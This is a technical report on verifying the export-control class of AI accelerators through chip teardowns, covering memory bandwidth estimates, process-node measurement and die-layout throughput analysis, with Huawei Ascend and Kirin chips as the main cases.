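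The 910C's area does not affect its class, because area matters only for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800. Patel and colleagues credit a system of 384 of these chips with 300,000 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, or about 781 per chip. That gives each chip a TPP of 12,500 and, over 1,330 square millimetres, a performance density of 9.4. The TPP alone is enough to put it in the upper tier.

Finally, the technician can look for markings on the die. Designers often put a name or number in the metal layers. To read it, the technician may have to take the die out of the package and polish or etch away material, which destroys the chip. *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis*, from TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and sells the results, identifies a die called WH231203 inside a package called Hi36C0-GFCV110. If the same die turned up under a different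 package number, an inspector would know that the two products shared a design. The die doesn't always have a separate name to compare. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series* (2026) lists the die under the package's designation.

A marking on a compute die usually identifies the designer, who may have hired any of several foundries. To identify the foundry, an analyst has to measure the features of the manufacturing process. Memory dies are easier to trace to their manufacturer because the large memory makers design and manufacture their own.

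### Bounding memory capacity and bandwidth

Two formulas connect the contents of the package to the memory figures on a datasheet:

capacity = stacks × memory dies per stack × capacity of each die

bandwidth = stacks × data wires per stack × data rate of each wire ÷ 8

The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. An inspector can count the stacks in an X-ray image and the dies within a stack in a CT scan or a cross-section. An "8-high" stack normally has nine layers, because the count excludes the base die at the bottom, which handles communication and stores no data. The inspector can get the number of wires from the memory's generation and the fastest rated speed from the maker's part number, but the speed at which the chip actually drives the wires is a setting, as with the H200.

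The Ascend 910C shows how these numbers relate. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China's 13 million stockpiled HBM stacks would be enough for 1.6 million of these chips, which implies eight stacks each. Epoch AI describes the Samsung part of the stockpile as largely 8-high HBM2E, a generation that went on sale in 2020. Epoch AI lists the 910C with 128 gigabytes of memory. With eight dies per stack, the chip has 64 memory dies, so each must hold 2 gigabytes, an ordinary size for HBM2E. The bandwidth is about 3,200 gigabytes per second, or 3.1 billion bits per second on each wire.

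Samsung rated its HBM2E at 3.2 billion bits per second per wire, and SK Hynix rated its version at 3.6 billion. At those ratings, eight Samsung stacks could supply about 3,280 gigabytes per second and eight SK Hynix stacks about 3,690. The maker matters if a limit falls between those figures. To reach the limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second set in January 2026, the wires would have to run at 6.3 billion bits per second, far beyond either company's rating. An inspector who identified eight stacks of HBM2E and checked the board for other memory could therefore place the chip under that limit without switching it on, whichever company made the stacks.

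Newer memory leaves less room for such conclusions. The table uses typical rated speeds, and some products exceed them.

| Generation | Data wires per stack | Rated speed per wire (billion bits/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Stacks needed to reach 6,500 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 15 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 8 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2 | 1,178 | 6 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 4 |

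AMD's MI325X has eight stacks of HBM3E, which could supply roughly 9,400 gigabytes per second at the rated speed in the table. AMD advertises 6,000 because the chip runs the memory below its rated speed. Inspecting the package alone therefore can't show that this chip's memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Memory capacity is a poor guide to bandwidth. The Ascend 950PR has the same 128 gigabytes as the 910C but half the bandwidth, and Huawei lists 4,000 gigabytes per second for both the 96-gigabyte and the 144-gigabyte versions of the Ascend 950DT. Someone who examined only the compute die could not tell a 950DT from a 950PR, because both use the same die, even though the 950DT has two and a half times the bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR doesn't use ordinary HBM, partly because the memory modules in a purported image of the chip sit too far from the compute dies. That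 inference is reasonable, since HBM needs very short wires, but it relies on one image that may not be genuine, and Epoch AI allows for a custom or hybrid design.

Custom memory would also break the link between a stack's generation and its number of wires. Huawei plans to present an HBM design with 4,096 data wires in February 2027, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). An inspector who mistook such a stack for HBM4 would underestimate its bandwidth by half if the wires ran at the same speed. The title of Huawei's conference paper mentions memory controllers, which are logic circuits. If Huawei builds them into the stack on a non-planar process, the parties to an agreement would have to decide whether that layer counts as a logic die.

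### Identifying the memory of the Kirin 9030

Ahmad and Wagner, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor in the Mate 80 series, and published an unusually detailed identification of its memory in June 2026. The processor uses LPDDR5X, the low-power memory common in phones, but an inspector could use the same steps on an accelerator.

The package has four layers. From top to bottom, they are a small package containing the memory, a wiring layer made of organic material, the processor die, and the base that connects to the phone's circuit board. Only the processor and memory dies contain silicon. Solder bumps join the memory package to the wiring layer, so the analysts could remove the memory package as a unit and photograph what remained.

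The analysts found two stacks of four memory dies in the Kirin 9030 Pro. Samsung's initials were visible on a die, and the analysts identified the part as K4L2E165YD. This is a 12-gigabit die rated at 9.6 billion bits per second per wire, and Samsung makes it on a process that has been in volume production since 2022. Eight of these dies hold 96 gigabits, or 12 gigabytes, which matches the phone's specification.

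They also obtained versions of the more expensive Pro Max with 16 gigabytes. Some had Samsung memory and others had memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. The CXMT package bore the part number CXDD7JEDM and a date code for week 45 of 2025. It also held two stacks of four dies, so each die must store 16 gigabits. The analysts inferred the dimensions of the dies from a CT scan and found them consistent with about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, the known density of CXMT's fourth-generation process. At that density, a 16-gigabit die would measure roughly 53 square millimetres.

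The markings, die count and density are all consistent with CXMT, so the identification is fairly secure. Density is the most useful of the three against a forger, who can't change how many bits fit on a square millimetre as easily as reprint a label. It isn't conclusive, however, since several makers have processes of similar density.

The mix of suppliers is the more troublesome finding for an inspector. Two phones of the same model, with the same processor and advertised memory, contained parts from different companies. Ahmad and Wagner don't report how many phones they opened, so their teardown gives no estimate of how common each supplier is. Accelerators may soon vary more. According to Stan, Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM, so two chips with the same name could differ in memory maker and perhaps in speed.

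### Who made the Ascend 910B and 910C

For some time after the Ascend 910B appeared, the press reported that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had made it. Die photographs available at the time showed that its layout differed from that of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made, but they did not show which foundry had made the 910B.

In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die in a 910B. Freifeld (2024), in *Exclusive-TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding*, reported for Reuters that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing and that TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department. The sources for this account were unnamed, and one spoke only of what looked like a TSMC chip. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) says TechInsights took apart "at least one" accelerator.

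One unit was enough to show that TSMC dies had reached Huawei. According to reports collected in TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024), Huawei had ordered them through Sophgo, another Chinese company. Sophgo denied any connection, but TSMC stopped supplying it and the US government later sanctioned it. Companies in China packaged the dies into accelerators.

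The 910C combines two 910B dies in one package. TechInsights (2025) said in August 2025 that it had received one and completed its first analyses. In October it said it had found TSMC dies in "multiple samples", according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). It also found HBM2E from Samsung in one sample and from SK Hynix in another, so it examined at least two chips. TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the same as those TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not newer or more advanced ones. SK Hynix told Bloomberg that it had stopped all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business relationship with the company. Neither statement rules out purchases through intermediaries, and nobody has established when Huawei got the memory.

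Patel and colleagues made a broader claim in April 2025, that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs and that every one contained TSMC dies. The claim is hard to assess because they didn't say how many chips it covered, and outsiders don't know how the buyers got them. If SMIC had made the dies for half of all 910Cs, two chips picked at random would still both contain TSMC dies one time in four.

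Production estimates don't settle SMIC's share either. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the 2024 units had a single die, the two years together would have needed about 2 million dies, so the TSMC dies alone could have been enough, even with considerable losses in packaging. But Patel and colleagues state in the same article that the output includes SMIC dies. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which would have to wait for memory, and they rejected a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips as far too low. The teardowns are consistent with a small SMIC share in the finished chips of that period, but they can't exclude a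 substantial one. For the Ascend 950, Epoch AI expects Huawei to depend much more on SMIC.

Origin does not affect TPP or performance density, so none of this changes the class of a 910C. But knowing the origin can help analysts classify a chip. If they know that a die came from TSMC's 7 nm process, they know that its transistors are non-planar and that its whole area counts toward performance density. Identifying the memory's maker and part also lets them look up its rated speed.

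### Stacked dies and performance density

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, another phone processor, in September 2026. Its circuit is divided between two stacked dies. Huawei calls this design LogicFolding, and it is meant to shorten the wires and fit more transistors into the same footprint without access to the most advanced manufacturing machines.

Huawei claims that transistor density rose from 155 million per square millimetre in the previous generation to 238 million (TechNode, 2026). *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) describes this as a 55 percent gain on the same process node. Ahmad and Wagner explained before the launch that Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers and divides by the package's footprint, so the figure is not comparable with a foundry's density for one layer. If the upper layer of the new chip still has 155 million transistors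 per square millimetre, the lower one adds only about 83 million.

Two sets of teardown results appeared within weeks. The analysis firm Kurnal Insights photographed both dies, and *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that each measures 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres, or 120.65 square millimetres. Because the dies are the same size, someone measuring the chip from above would see one outline and could miss half of the silicon.

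The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice through the chip, and Bùi summarises the results in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Copper contacts on the faces of the two dies join them directly. The upper die contains most of the computing circuits, and the lower one contains cache memory, input-output circuits and the circuits that generate clock signals. Geekerwan attributes the upper die to SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one to the older N+2 process. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed these attributions, but if they are right, the claim about "the same process node" fits only the upper die. About 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die to the base of the package, and the clearance around them takes up about 8 percent of that die's usable area.

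The results leave some doubt about how much logic Huawei has stacked, a question Downing (2026) also raises in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. The report on Kurnal's photographs describes the lower die simply as memory and cache. But according to Bùi, each major block spans both dies; in the fastest processor core, for example, most of the arithmetic is on the upper die and the caches are directly underneath.

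This could decide an accelerator's class, though for a phone processor it is only a technical curiosity. Suppose a data-centre chip has a TPP of 2,380 and two stacked dies of 400 square millimetres each, both with non-planar transistors. If only the upper die counts, the chip's performance density is 5.95 and it falls in the upper tier. If both count, the density is 2.98 and the chip is outside both tiers.

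The American definition of applicable die area does not clearly settle whether the lower Kirin die, which is full of cache, should be treated as logic or as memory, like an HBM stack. Logic seems the more natural reading, because SMIC apparently makes the die on a logic process and it also has input-output and clock circuits. On that reading, its whole area counts, including the 8 percent lost to vertical connections.

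That reading also makes it easier for a designer to lower performance density by adding silicon. Extra silicon in a flat package takes up space that could hold another compute die or memory stack, but silicon placed under the compute die doesn't enlarge the footprint and can hold useful cache made on an older process. Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip with LogicFolding before 2030, but Nvidia reportedly plans stacked dies for its Feynman generation in 2028. An agreement could close the gap by specifying whether stacked area counts once or for every layer. The inspector would still have to cut through the stack to see whether the lower die's transistors are planar.

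## Measuring the manufacturing process inside the die

A cross-section of the silicon shows whether a die's transistors are planar. A modern fin is eight or nine times as tall as it is wide, so an analyst can hardly mistake it for a flat transistor. One good image per die is therefore enough to determine whether the die's area could count towards performance density. The same image shows the spacing of the transistors and wires, from which a laboratory can identify the process node and often the foundry.

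### Where to cut and what to measure

Visible light has a wavelength of at least 400 nm, far too long to separate features a few tens of nanometres apart, so analysts use electron microscopes. They usually destroy more than one chip. They remove the first chip's wiring layer by layer, a process called delayering, and photograph the surface from above to locate each circuit. They use an ion beam to cut a thin slice from a chosen spot on the second chip. A transmission electron microscope (TEM) then sends electrons through the slice to produce a side view of the chip's structure.

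The direction of the cut determines which features an analyst can measure. Fins run across the die in parallel lines, and the gates, which switch the transistors on and off, cross them at right angles. Seeing both end-on therefore takes two cuts, one across the fins and one across the gates. The wiring layers above them, numbered upwards from M0, alternate in direction, so an analyst can measure M0 and M2 in the cut across the fins but needs the cut across the gates for M1 and M3.

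Most of the useful measurements are pitches. A pitch is the distance from a point on one feature to the same point on the next, such as between the left edges of neighbouring gates. Pitches are easier to measure than widths because they repeat. An image 562 nm wide contains nine or ten gates at a pitch of 57 nm, so an error of 2 nm in the distance between the first and last gates changes the measured pitch by about 0.2 nm.

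The other important distance is the cell height. Designers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that they place in rows, and every cell in a row has the same height. Gate pitch and cell height together largely determine the area of a given circuit.

### The Kirin 9030 beside a TSMC chip

For their teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner also cut open a MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. N6 and SMIC's N+3 both descend from 7 nm processes. TSMC prints some layers of N6 with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC must use older deep-ultraviolet machines, which print with longer wavelengths.

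| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch (nm) | not given | 30–32 | 34 |
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| M0 pitch (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| M1 pitch (nm) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch (nm) | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| M3 pitch (nm) | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| Logic density (million transistors/mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Most values in the N+2 column are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report. The N+2 density calculation assumes that N+2 cells span as many gate pitches as N+3 cells.

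A laboratory could easily tell SMIC's N+3 from TSMC's N6, even though they have the same gate pitch and nearly the same density. SMIC fits three M1 wires into the space of two gates, while TSMC uses one wire per gate, so their M1 pitches differ by 19 nm. SMIC also places the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which reduces the cell's height, while N6 places it to one side. These features identify the process because a foundry can't change them without redesigning its cells.

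### How density is calculated

The density figures come from a formula that Mark Bohr, then Intel's director of process architecture and integration, proposed in 2017, according to WikiChip:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND cell ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop cell ÷ its area)

A NAND gate is one of the smallest logic cells, with two inputs and four transistors. The flip-flop is a large cell that stores one bit and includes circuitry for testing. Bohr explained in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess* that the weights of 60 and 40 percent reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in typical designs. He wanted every chipmaker to publish the figure and noted that reverse-engineering firms could check it.

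On N+3, a NAND cell is three gate pitches wide, two for its inputs and one for the boundary with its neighbour. Its area is 3 × 57 × 228 = 38,988 square nanometres and it holds four transistors, which gives a density of 102.6 million per square millimetre. Since Ahmad and Wagner give 113.4 million for the whole formula, the flip-flop part must be about 130 million.

By the same arithmetic, little evidence separates N+3 from N6. Their gate pitches are equal, so SMIC's 5.3 percent lead in density comes entirely from a 12 nm difference in cell height, which is also 5.3 percent.

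Real chips rarely match the formula. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made on a 7 nm-family process, has about 65 million transistors per square millimetre over the whole die, partly because wiring and input-output circuits take up space. On-chip memory, or SRAM, raises the density. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the densest SRAM cell possible on N+3 takes up 0.026 square micrometres. It has six transistors, so its density would be about 230 million per square millimetre, twice that of the logic. Huawei's large caches reach roughly two thirds of that once the supporting circuits are included. Bohr recommended reporting SRAM separately because the amount varies so much between chips.

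In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), Huawei again puts the density of the Kirin 9030's generation at roughly 155 million transistors per square millimetre, 37 percent above Ahmad and Wagner's figure. The chip has a single layer of logic, so stacking can't explain the gap. Perhaps Huawei included the cache. A treaty that mentioned density would have to define the term.

### How far to trust the measurements

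Ahmad and Wagner warn that they measured the smallest features from "a handful of cuts" and that readers should treat the absolute values as approximate. They are more confident in the comparison between N+3 and N6. N+3's fins are consistently less rounded at the top and are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6.

The Helio G99 gives a rough idea of the size of the errors, because analysts already knew a good deal about TSMC's process. The usual figure for the fin pitch of N7, the predecessor of N6, is 33 nm, and TSMC did not shrink the pitches directly when it developed N6. Ahmad and Wagner measured 34 nm, 3 percent more. They measured about 43 nm for M2 instead of the expected 40 nm, and attributed the difference to sparse wiring at that spot. If a designer leaves some of the available tracks empty, the wires are further apart than the minimum the process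 allows. An inspector who made a single cut in such a place would mistake the process for an older one.

An error of 3 percent in both the gate pitch and the cell height would change the density by 6 percent, enough to put N6 ahead of N+3. If the microscope's scale were off by 3 percent for both chips, the error would cancel out of the comparison, which is a good reason to measure a known chip on the same instrument. The evidence that N+3 is about as dense as N6 is strong, but the evidence that it is denser is much weaker.

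Analysts can also cut in the wrong place. While looking for logic in the Kirin's graphics processor, Ahmad and Wagner found a strange type of cell with three fins of one polarity and five of the other. They realized they had cut through a block of SRAM beside the logic instead only after mapping the chemical elements in the slice with X-rays.

Some conclusions require inference as well as measurement. Deep-ultraviolet machines can print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. A foundry can halve that to 40 nm by coating the sides of each printed line and using the coatings as a new pattern, and it can repeat the process to halve the spacing again. At a spacing of 32.5 nm, M0 needs the second round, and its wires alternate in width between 21.5 and 24 nm, as expected from this method. Ahmad and Wagner don't say which layers of either chip used EUV, because a cross-section shows how many times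 a foundry divided the pattern but not the wavelength it used. Their reconstruction of how SMIC prints the fins is less certain because it assumes a uniform grid of about 32 nm, but the gaps they measured between groups of fins, 78 and 88 nm, are not multiples of 32.

### What the second laboratory found

Six months earlier, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had reported that the Kirin 9030's dimensions were those of a new SMIC process, tighter than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Observers had guessed that the process was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2, and SMIC had published no roadmap that could identify it. In March, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) added more microscopy and a study of the materials. For its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, TechInsights measured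 the metal pitch on every wiring level and reconstructed the full set of masks, the stencils through which a foundry projects each layer's pattern.

TechInsights sells its measurements, and its public summaries give no pitch or density for the Kirin 9030, so outsiders can compare the two laboratories' rankings but not their numbers. Both laboratories place N+3 between N+2 and commercial 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future SMIC process with a density of 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre would be on par with TSMC's N5, and N+3's density is 18 percent lower. A government that wanted to confirm the 57 nm gate pitch would have to buy TechInsights' report or cut up a phone chip itself.

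Even a close reading of a summary can't replace the data. In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*, Anton Shilov took TechInsights' description of N+3 as a "scaled extension" of N+2 to mean that the fin and gate pitches had hardly changed. Ahmad and Wagner later found that the gate pitch had shrunk by 9.5 percent.

### The metal pitch of Intel 18A

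The most quoted number from the Kirin 9030 is its M0 pitch of 32.5 nm, which SMIC achieved without EUV. That is about 10 percent smaller than the 36 nm minimum metal pitch of Panther Lake, the first processors Intel sold on its 18A process, even though 18A is much more advanced than SMIC's process.

Although N+3's M0 wires are closer together than Intel's, Ahmad and Wagner calculate that N+3 is 38 percent less dense than Intel's high-density cells, which implies about 184 million transistors per square millimetre for Intel. M0 pitch is a poor guide to cell size because M0 only connects points inside a cell. Intel also moved the power supply wires to the back of the die, which leaves more room on the front, so its M0 wires don't need to be as close together. SMIC fits five M0 tracks between the power wires of each row in N+3, compared with four in N+2 and N6.

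The comparison also treats the metal pitch measured on Intel's Panther Lake as the limit of the 18A process. 18A supports a pitch of about 32 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, but Intel chose looser cells for Panther Lake because they run faster. An agreement that defined advanced manufacturing by the smallest metal pitch found on a chip would rank the Kirin 9030 above Panther Lake.

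### Two earlier Huawei processors

TechInsights' analysis of the Kirin 9000S in September 2023 shows how a laboratory narrows down an unfamiliar process. Huawei had released the chip in its Mate 60 Pro phone without saying who made it. TechInsights measured the die at 107 square millimetres, only 2 percent larger than the older Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on a 5 nm process, so die size was little help in identifying the process. Features on the die suggested that SMIC had made it. The first dimensions measured were smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than those of known 5 nm chips. The analysts then measured the gate pitch, the fin pitch and the lower metal layers, and concluded that the chip was made on SMIC's 7 nm process, N+2.

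A few months later Huawei began selling a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a processor called the Kirin 9006C. Its specifications suggested a 5 nm chip, and some observers concluded that SMIC had reached 5 nm. TechInsights took the laptop apart for Bloomberg News and found that TSMC had made the chip in 2020, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. According to TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*, the die had the same process node and stack of wiring layers as the Kirin 9000, and its date code showed that it was packaged in week 35 of 2020, about two weeks before American sanctions stopped TSMC's deliveries to Huawei. TechInsights later compared the two packages and stated that both contain the same die.

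The rumour had the right node but the wrong foundry. Specifications and test scores could have suggested a 5 nm process, but they could not have shown which foundry made the chip. TechInsights could identify the foundry quickly because it had already examined a Kirin 9000 and only had to look for a match. The Kirin 9030 was harder because no laboratory had a sample of N+3 to compare it with. Without a reference sample, analysts can establish that a process differs from every one they know and roughly where it ranks, but they have to infer the foundry from design habits and markings.

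### Error rates in a blind test

None of these investigations came with an error rate. The best measured rates for chip imaging come from a related task, finding unauthorised changes in a circuit. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) compared four manufactured chips with their design files, cell by cell. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one team secretly made ten changes to the design files for each chip instead. The other team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, took thousands of images of the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to look for cells that didn't match the file.

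| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where the software did not detect that one logic cell had replaced a similar-looking one. The sample is small, however. The team found all 30 changes on the three older chips, but a method that misses almost one change in ten would have a 5 percent chance of doing the same.

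The 517 false alarms are a tiny share of the 3.4 million cells, but they far outnumber the 40 real changes. On the 28 nm chip, the software flagged 367 cells, of which only seven had really been changed, so a person would have to check about 50 cells to find each real change. Dirt caused some of the errors. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that at 28 nm, one speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expect better results with a clean room and a microscope built for chips.

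Identifying only the node is easier. The pitches repeat millions of times, so a speck of dust hardly matters, and the inspector doesn't need the design file, which a rival state would be unlikely to hand over. The study is more relevant to checking a chip for hidden or altered circuits. At the speed of the 28 nm trial, imaging a die the size of the A100's for that purpose would take one microscope about three and a half years, and the finer features of a 7 nm chip would need higher magnification, which would slow the work further.

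A similar blind test for process identification would be cheap. A referee could send a laboratory unmarked dies from known foundries, including some made with processes the laboratory had never seen, and count the wrong answers. Neither TechInsights nor SemiAnalysis has published such a test.

### Looking inside with X-rays

An inspector might prefer not to destroy the chip, especially if it belongs to someone else. X-rays go much deeper into a chip than electrons, but no lens can focus them finely enough to show a transistor. In ptychography, which needs no such lens, researchers move the sample through a narrow X-ray beam in steps smaller than the beam's width and record the pattern of scattered rays at every step. The overlap between neighbouring spots gives a computer enough information to reconstruct a sharp image. The computer then combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional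 model, as in a CT scan.

The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that in 2024 a team at a Swiss research centre used this method to image part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nm, a world record. The team found that a slight wobble in the beam had been blurring earlier images. It replaced each long exposure with many short ones, sorted them by beam position, and added up those that matched.

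At 4 nm resolution, individual fins are visible. But the team had to destroy the chip, using an ion beam to cut out a pillar less than 5 micrometres across as the sample. Collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) says an upgrade of the synchrotron, the ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces the X-rays, could in theory reduce that to an hour.

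A variant called laminography works on flat samples and needs no pillar. The same institute used it on a chip with 16 nm fin transistors and reached a resolution of 18.9 nm. (The 4 nm record came from the pillar, though some press reports credit laminography.) A resolution of 18.9 nm is too coarse to separate fins 32 nm apart reliably, but it should be enough to measure a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, the two distances the density formula mostly depends on. An inspector could in principle estimate the density of an N+3 chip this way without slicing it.

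Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, concede that the method is still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They are looking for ways to reduce both the time it takes and the radiation dose, which can stop a chip from working even when it leaves the chip physically intact.

Equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory is much less capable. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, imaged a chip from the old 130 nm node and resolved details of 75 to 80 nm in its wiring. They first had to thin the chip to a few micrometres of wiring on a sliver of silicon. Fonseca and colleagues write that the industry has no great options in its own laboratories for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500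 nm. That is nearly nine times the gate pitch of the Kirin 9030.

Even the best X-ray images are less sharp than TEM images, by a factor of four or five according to Intel engineer Baohua Niu in Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips*. But the X-ray method covers up to 5 micrometres of depth, while a TEM slice shows only 10 to 30 nm. That depth would have helped with the misplaced cut in the Kirin's graphics processor, because the analysts could also have seen the neighbouring circuits.

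### What the node says about capability

Examining the process shows whether a die's area can count and roughly how many transistors the die can contain. The transistor estimate is relevant to the presumption that foundries have faced since 2025. At a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, the largest die that lithography machines can expose would hold about 97 billion logic transistors, although a die full of SRAM could hold more.

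The process node alone is not enough to determine a chip's throughput. The Helio G99 and the Kirin 9030 are made on processes of almost equal density, but the G99 is a 29-square-millimetre chip for phones costing about $100, and the Kirin 9030 is a flagship processor nearly five times as large. Among accelerators, the H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, yet if the two do use the same die design, a cross-section of either would show the same process.

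Density also doesn't show how fast the transistors can switch or how much power they need. The fastest processor core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, and Ahmad and Wagner found that one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work while drawing 1 watt. They attribute the gap partly to Huawei's designs and partly to Apple's newer TSMC process, whose transistors reach a given speed at a lower voltage. Some of these properties can be measured after a chip has been taken apart. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* provides electrical measurements of transistors in one of the chip's processor cores. Such data could help an inspector judge whether a claimed clock rate is plausible.

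A node finding can also mislead if people use it to predict what a country will build. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 will not be viable for data center AI chips, because they are much larger than phone processors and too many would have defects. If defects fall at random and half of all 140-square-millimetre phone dies have none, then less than 4 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies, the size used in the Ascend 910C, would have none. Makers can rescue many of the defective dies by switching off the faulty parts, so the real output would be higher. Yield limits how many accelerators SMIC could deliver and at what cost, but a finished N+3 accelerator could still exceed the capability threshold.

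## Estimating computing throughput from the layout of the die

A photograph of the whole die shows how many computing blocks the chip has, which a cross-section can't. Analysts photograph a delayered die and look for blocks that repeat. An accelerator's designer usually draws one core, a block with a matrix unit and its own small memories and control circuits, and copies it across the die. The analyst counts the copies and works out how many multipliers each one contains. Peak throughput is then

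operations per second = cores × multipliers per core × 2 × clock rate

The factor of 2 follows the usual convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Multiplying the result, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length gives the TPP. An analyst can get only some of these numbers from the photograph.

| Factor | What a photograph of the die gives |
|---|---|
| Die area | a measurement |
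| Cores on the die | a count |
| Multipliers per core | an inference from the size of the matrix unit and from related chips |
| Number formats | an inference from the maker's other designs |
| Clock rate | nothing |
| Cores switched off | usually nothing |

Counting cores works well if the analyst has seen that type of core before. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, from Tom's Hardware, presented die photographs by an analyst who posts as Kurnalsalts. In one of them, the analyst identified eight large AI cores on the Ascend 610. On a 2019 slide, Huawei divided the 610's memory bandwidth by eight, apparently among its cores, which supports the count.

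### The Ascend 910

Huawei's own engineers published an annotated photograph of the first Ascend 910. Liao, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *DaVinci*, give the compute die as 31.25 by 14.6 millimetres, or 456 square millimetres, with 32 cores of 1.9 by 3 millimetres. The matrix unit in each core measures 1.6 by 1.2 millimetres and multiplies two 16-by-16 grids of 16-bit numbers in every clock cycle. Each of the 256 results needs 16 multiplications, so the unit has 4,096 multipliers. TechInsights lists the clock at 1.0 billion cycles a second (1.0 GHz), which gives

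32 × 4,096 × 2 × 1.0 billion ≈ 262 trillion operations per second.

Huawei (2019) announced 256 teraFLOPS at launch. The 2.4 percent difference probably comes from rounding each core to 8 teraFLOPS, but it is larger than the 1.3 percent by which Nvidia's H20 falls below its threshold.

Huawei's figure gives a TPP of 4,096, which is below 4,800, but the performance density is 9.0, so the chip is in the upper tier. Including the package's 168-square-millimetre input-output die would lower the density to 6.6, which would still put the chip in that tier.

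The close match is weak evidence for the method, because Huawei supplied the number of multipliers as well as the final figure. Huawei also sold the design at more than one speed. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed technical documents for the chips and more than 20 server products, and found five models of the first 910, with 30 to 32 active cores. The fastest appears to reach 320 teraFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 5,120 and requires a clock speed of about 1.22 GHz if all 32 cores are active. Two chips with the same layout can therefore be on opposite sides of the 4,800 TPP threshold, and only the density test puts both in the upper tier.

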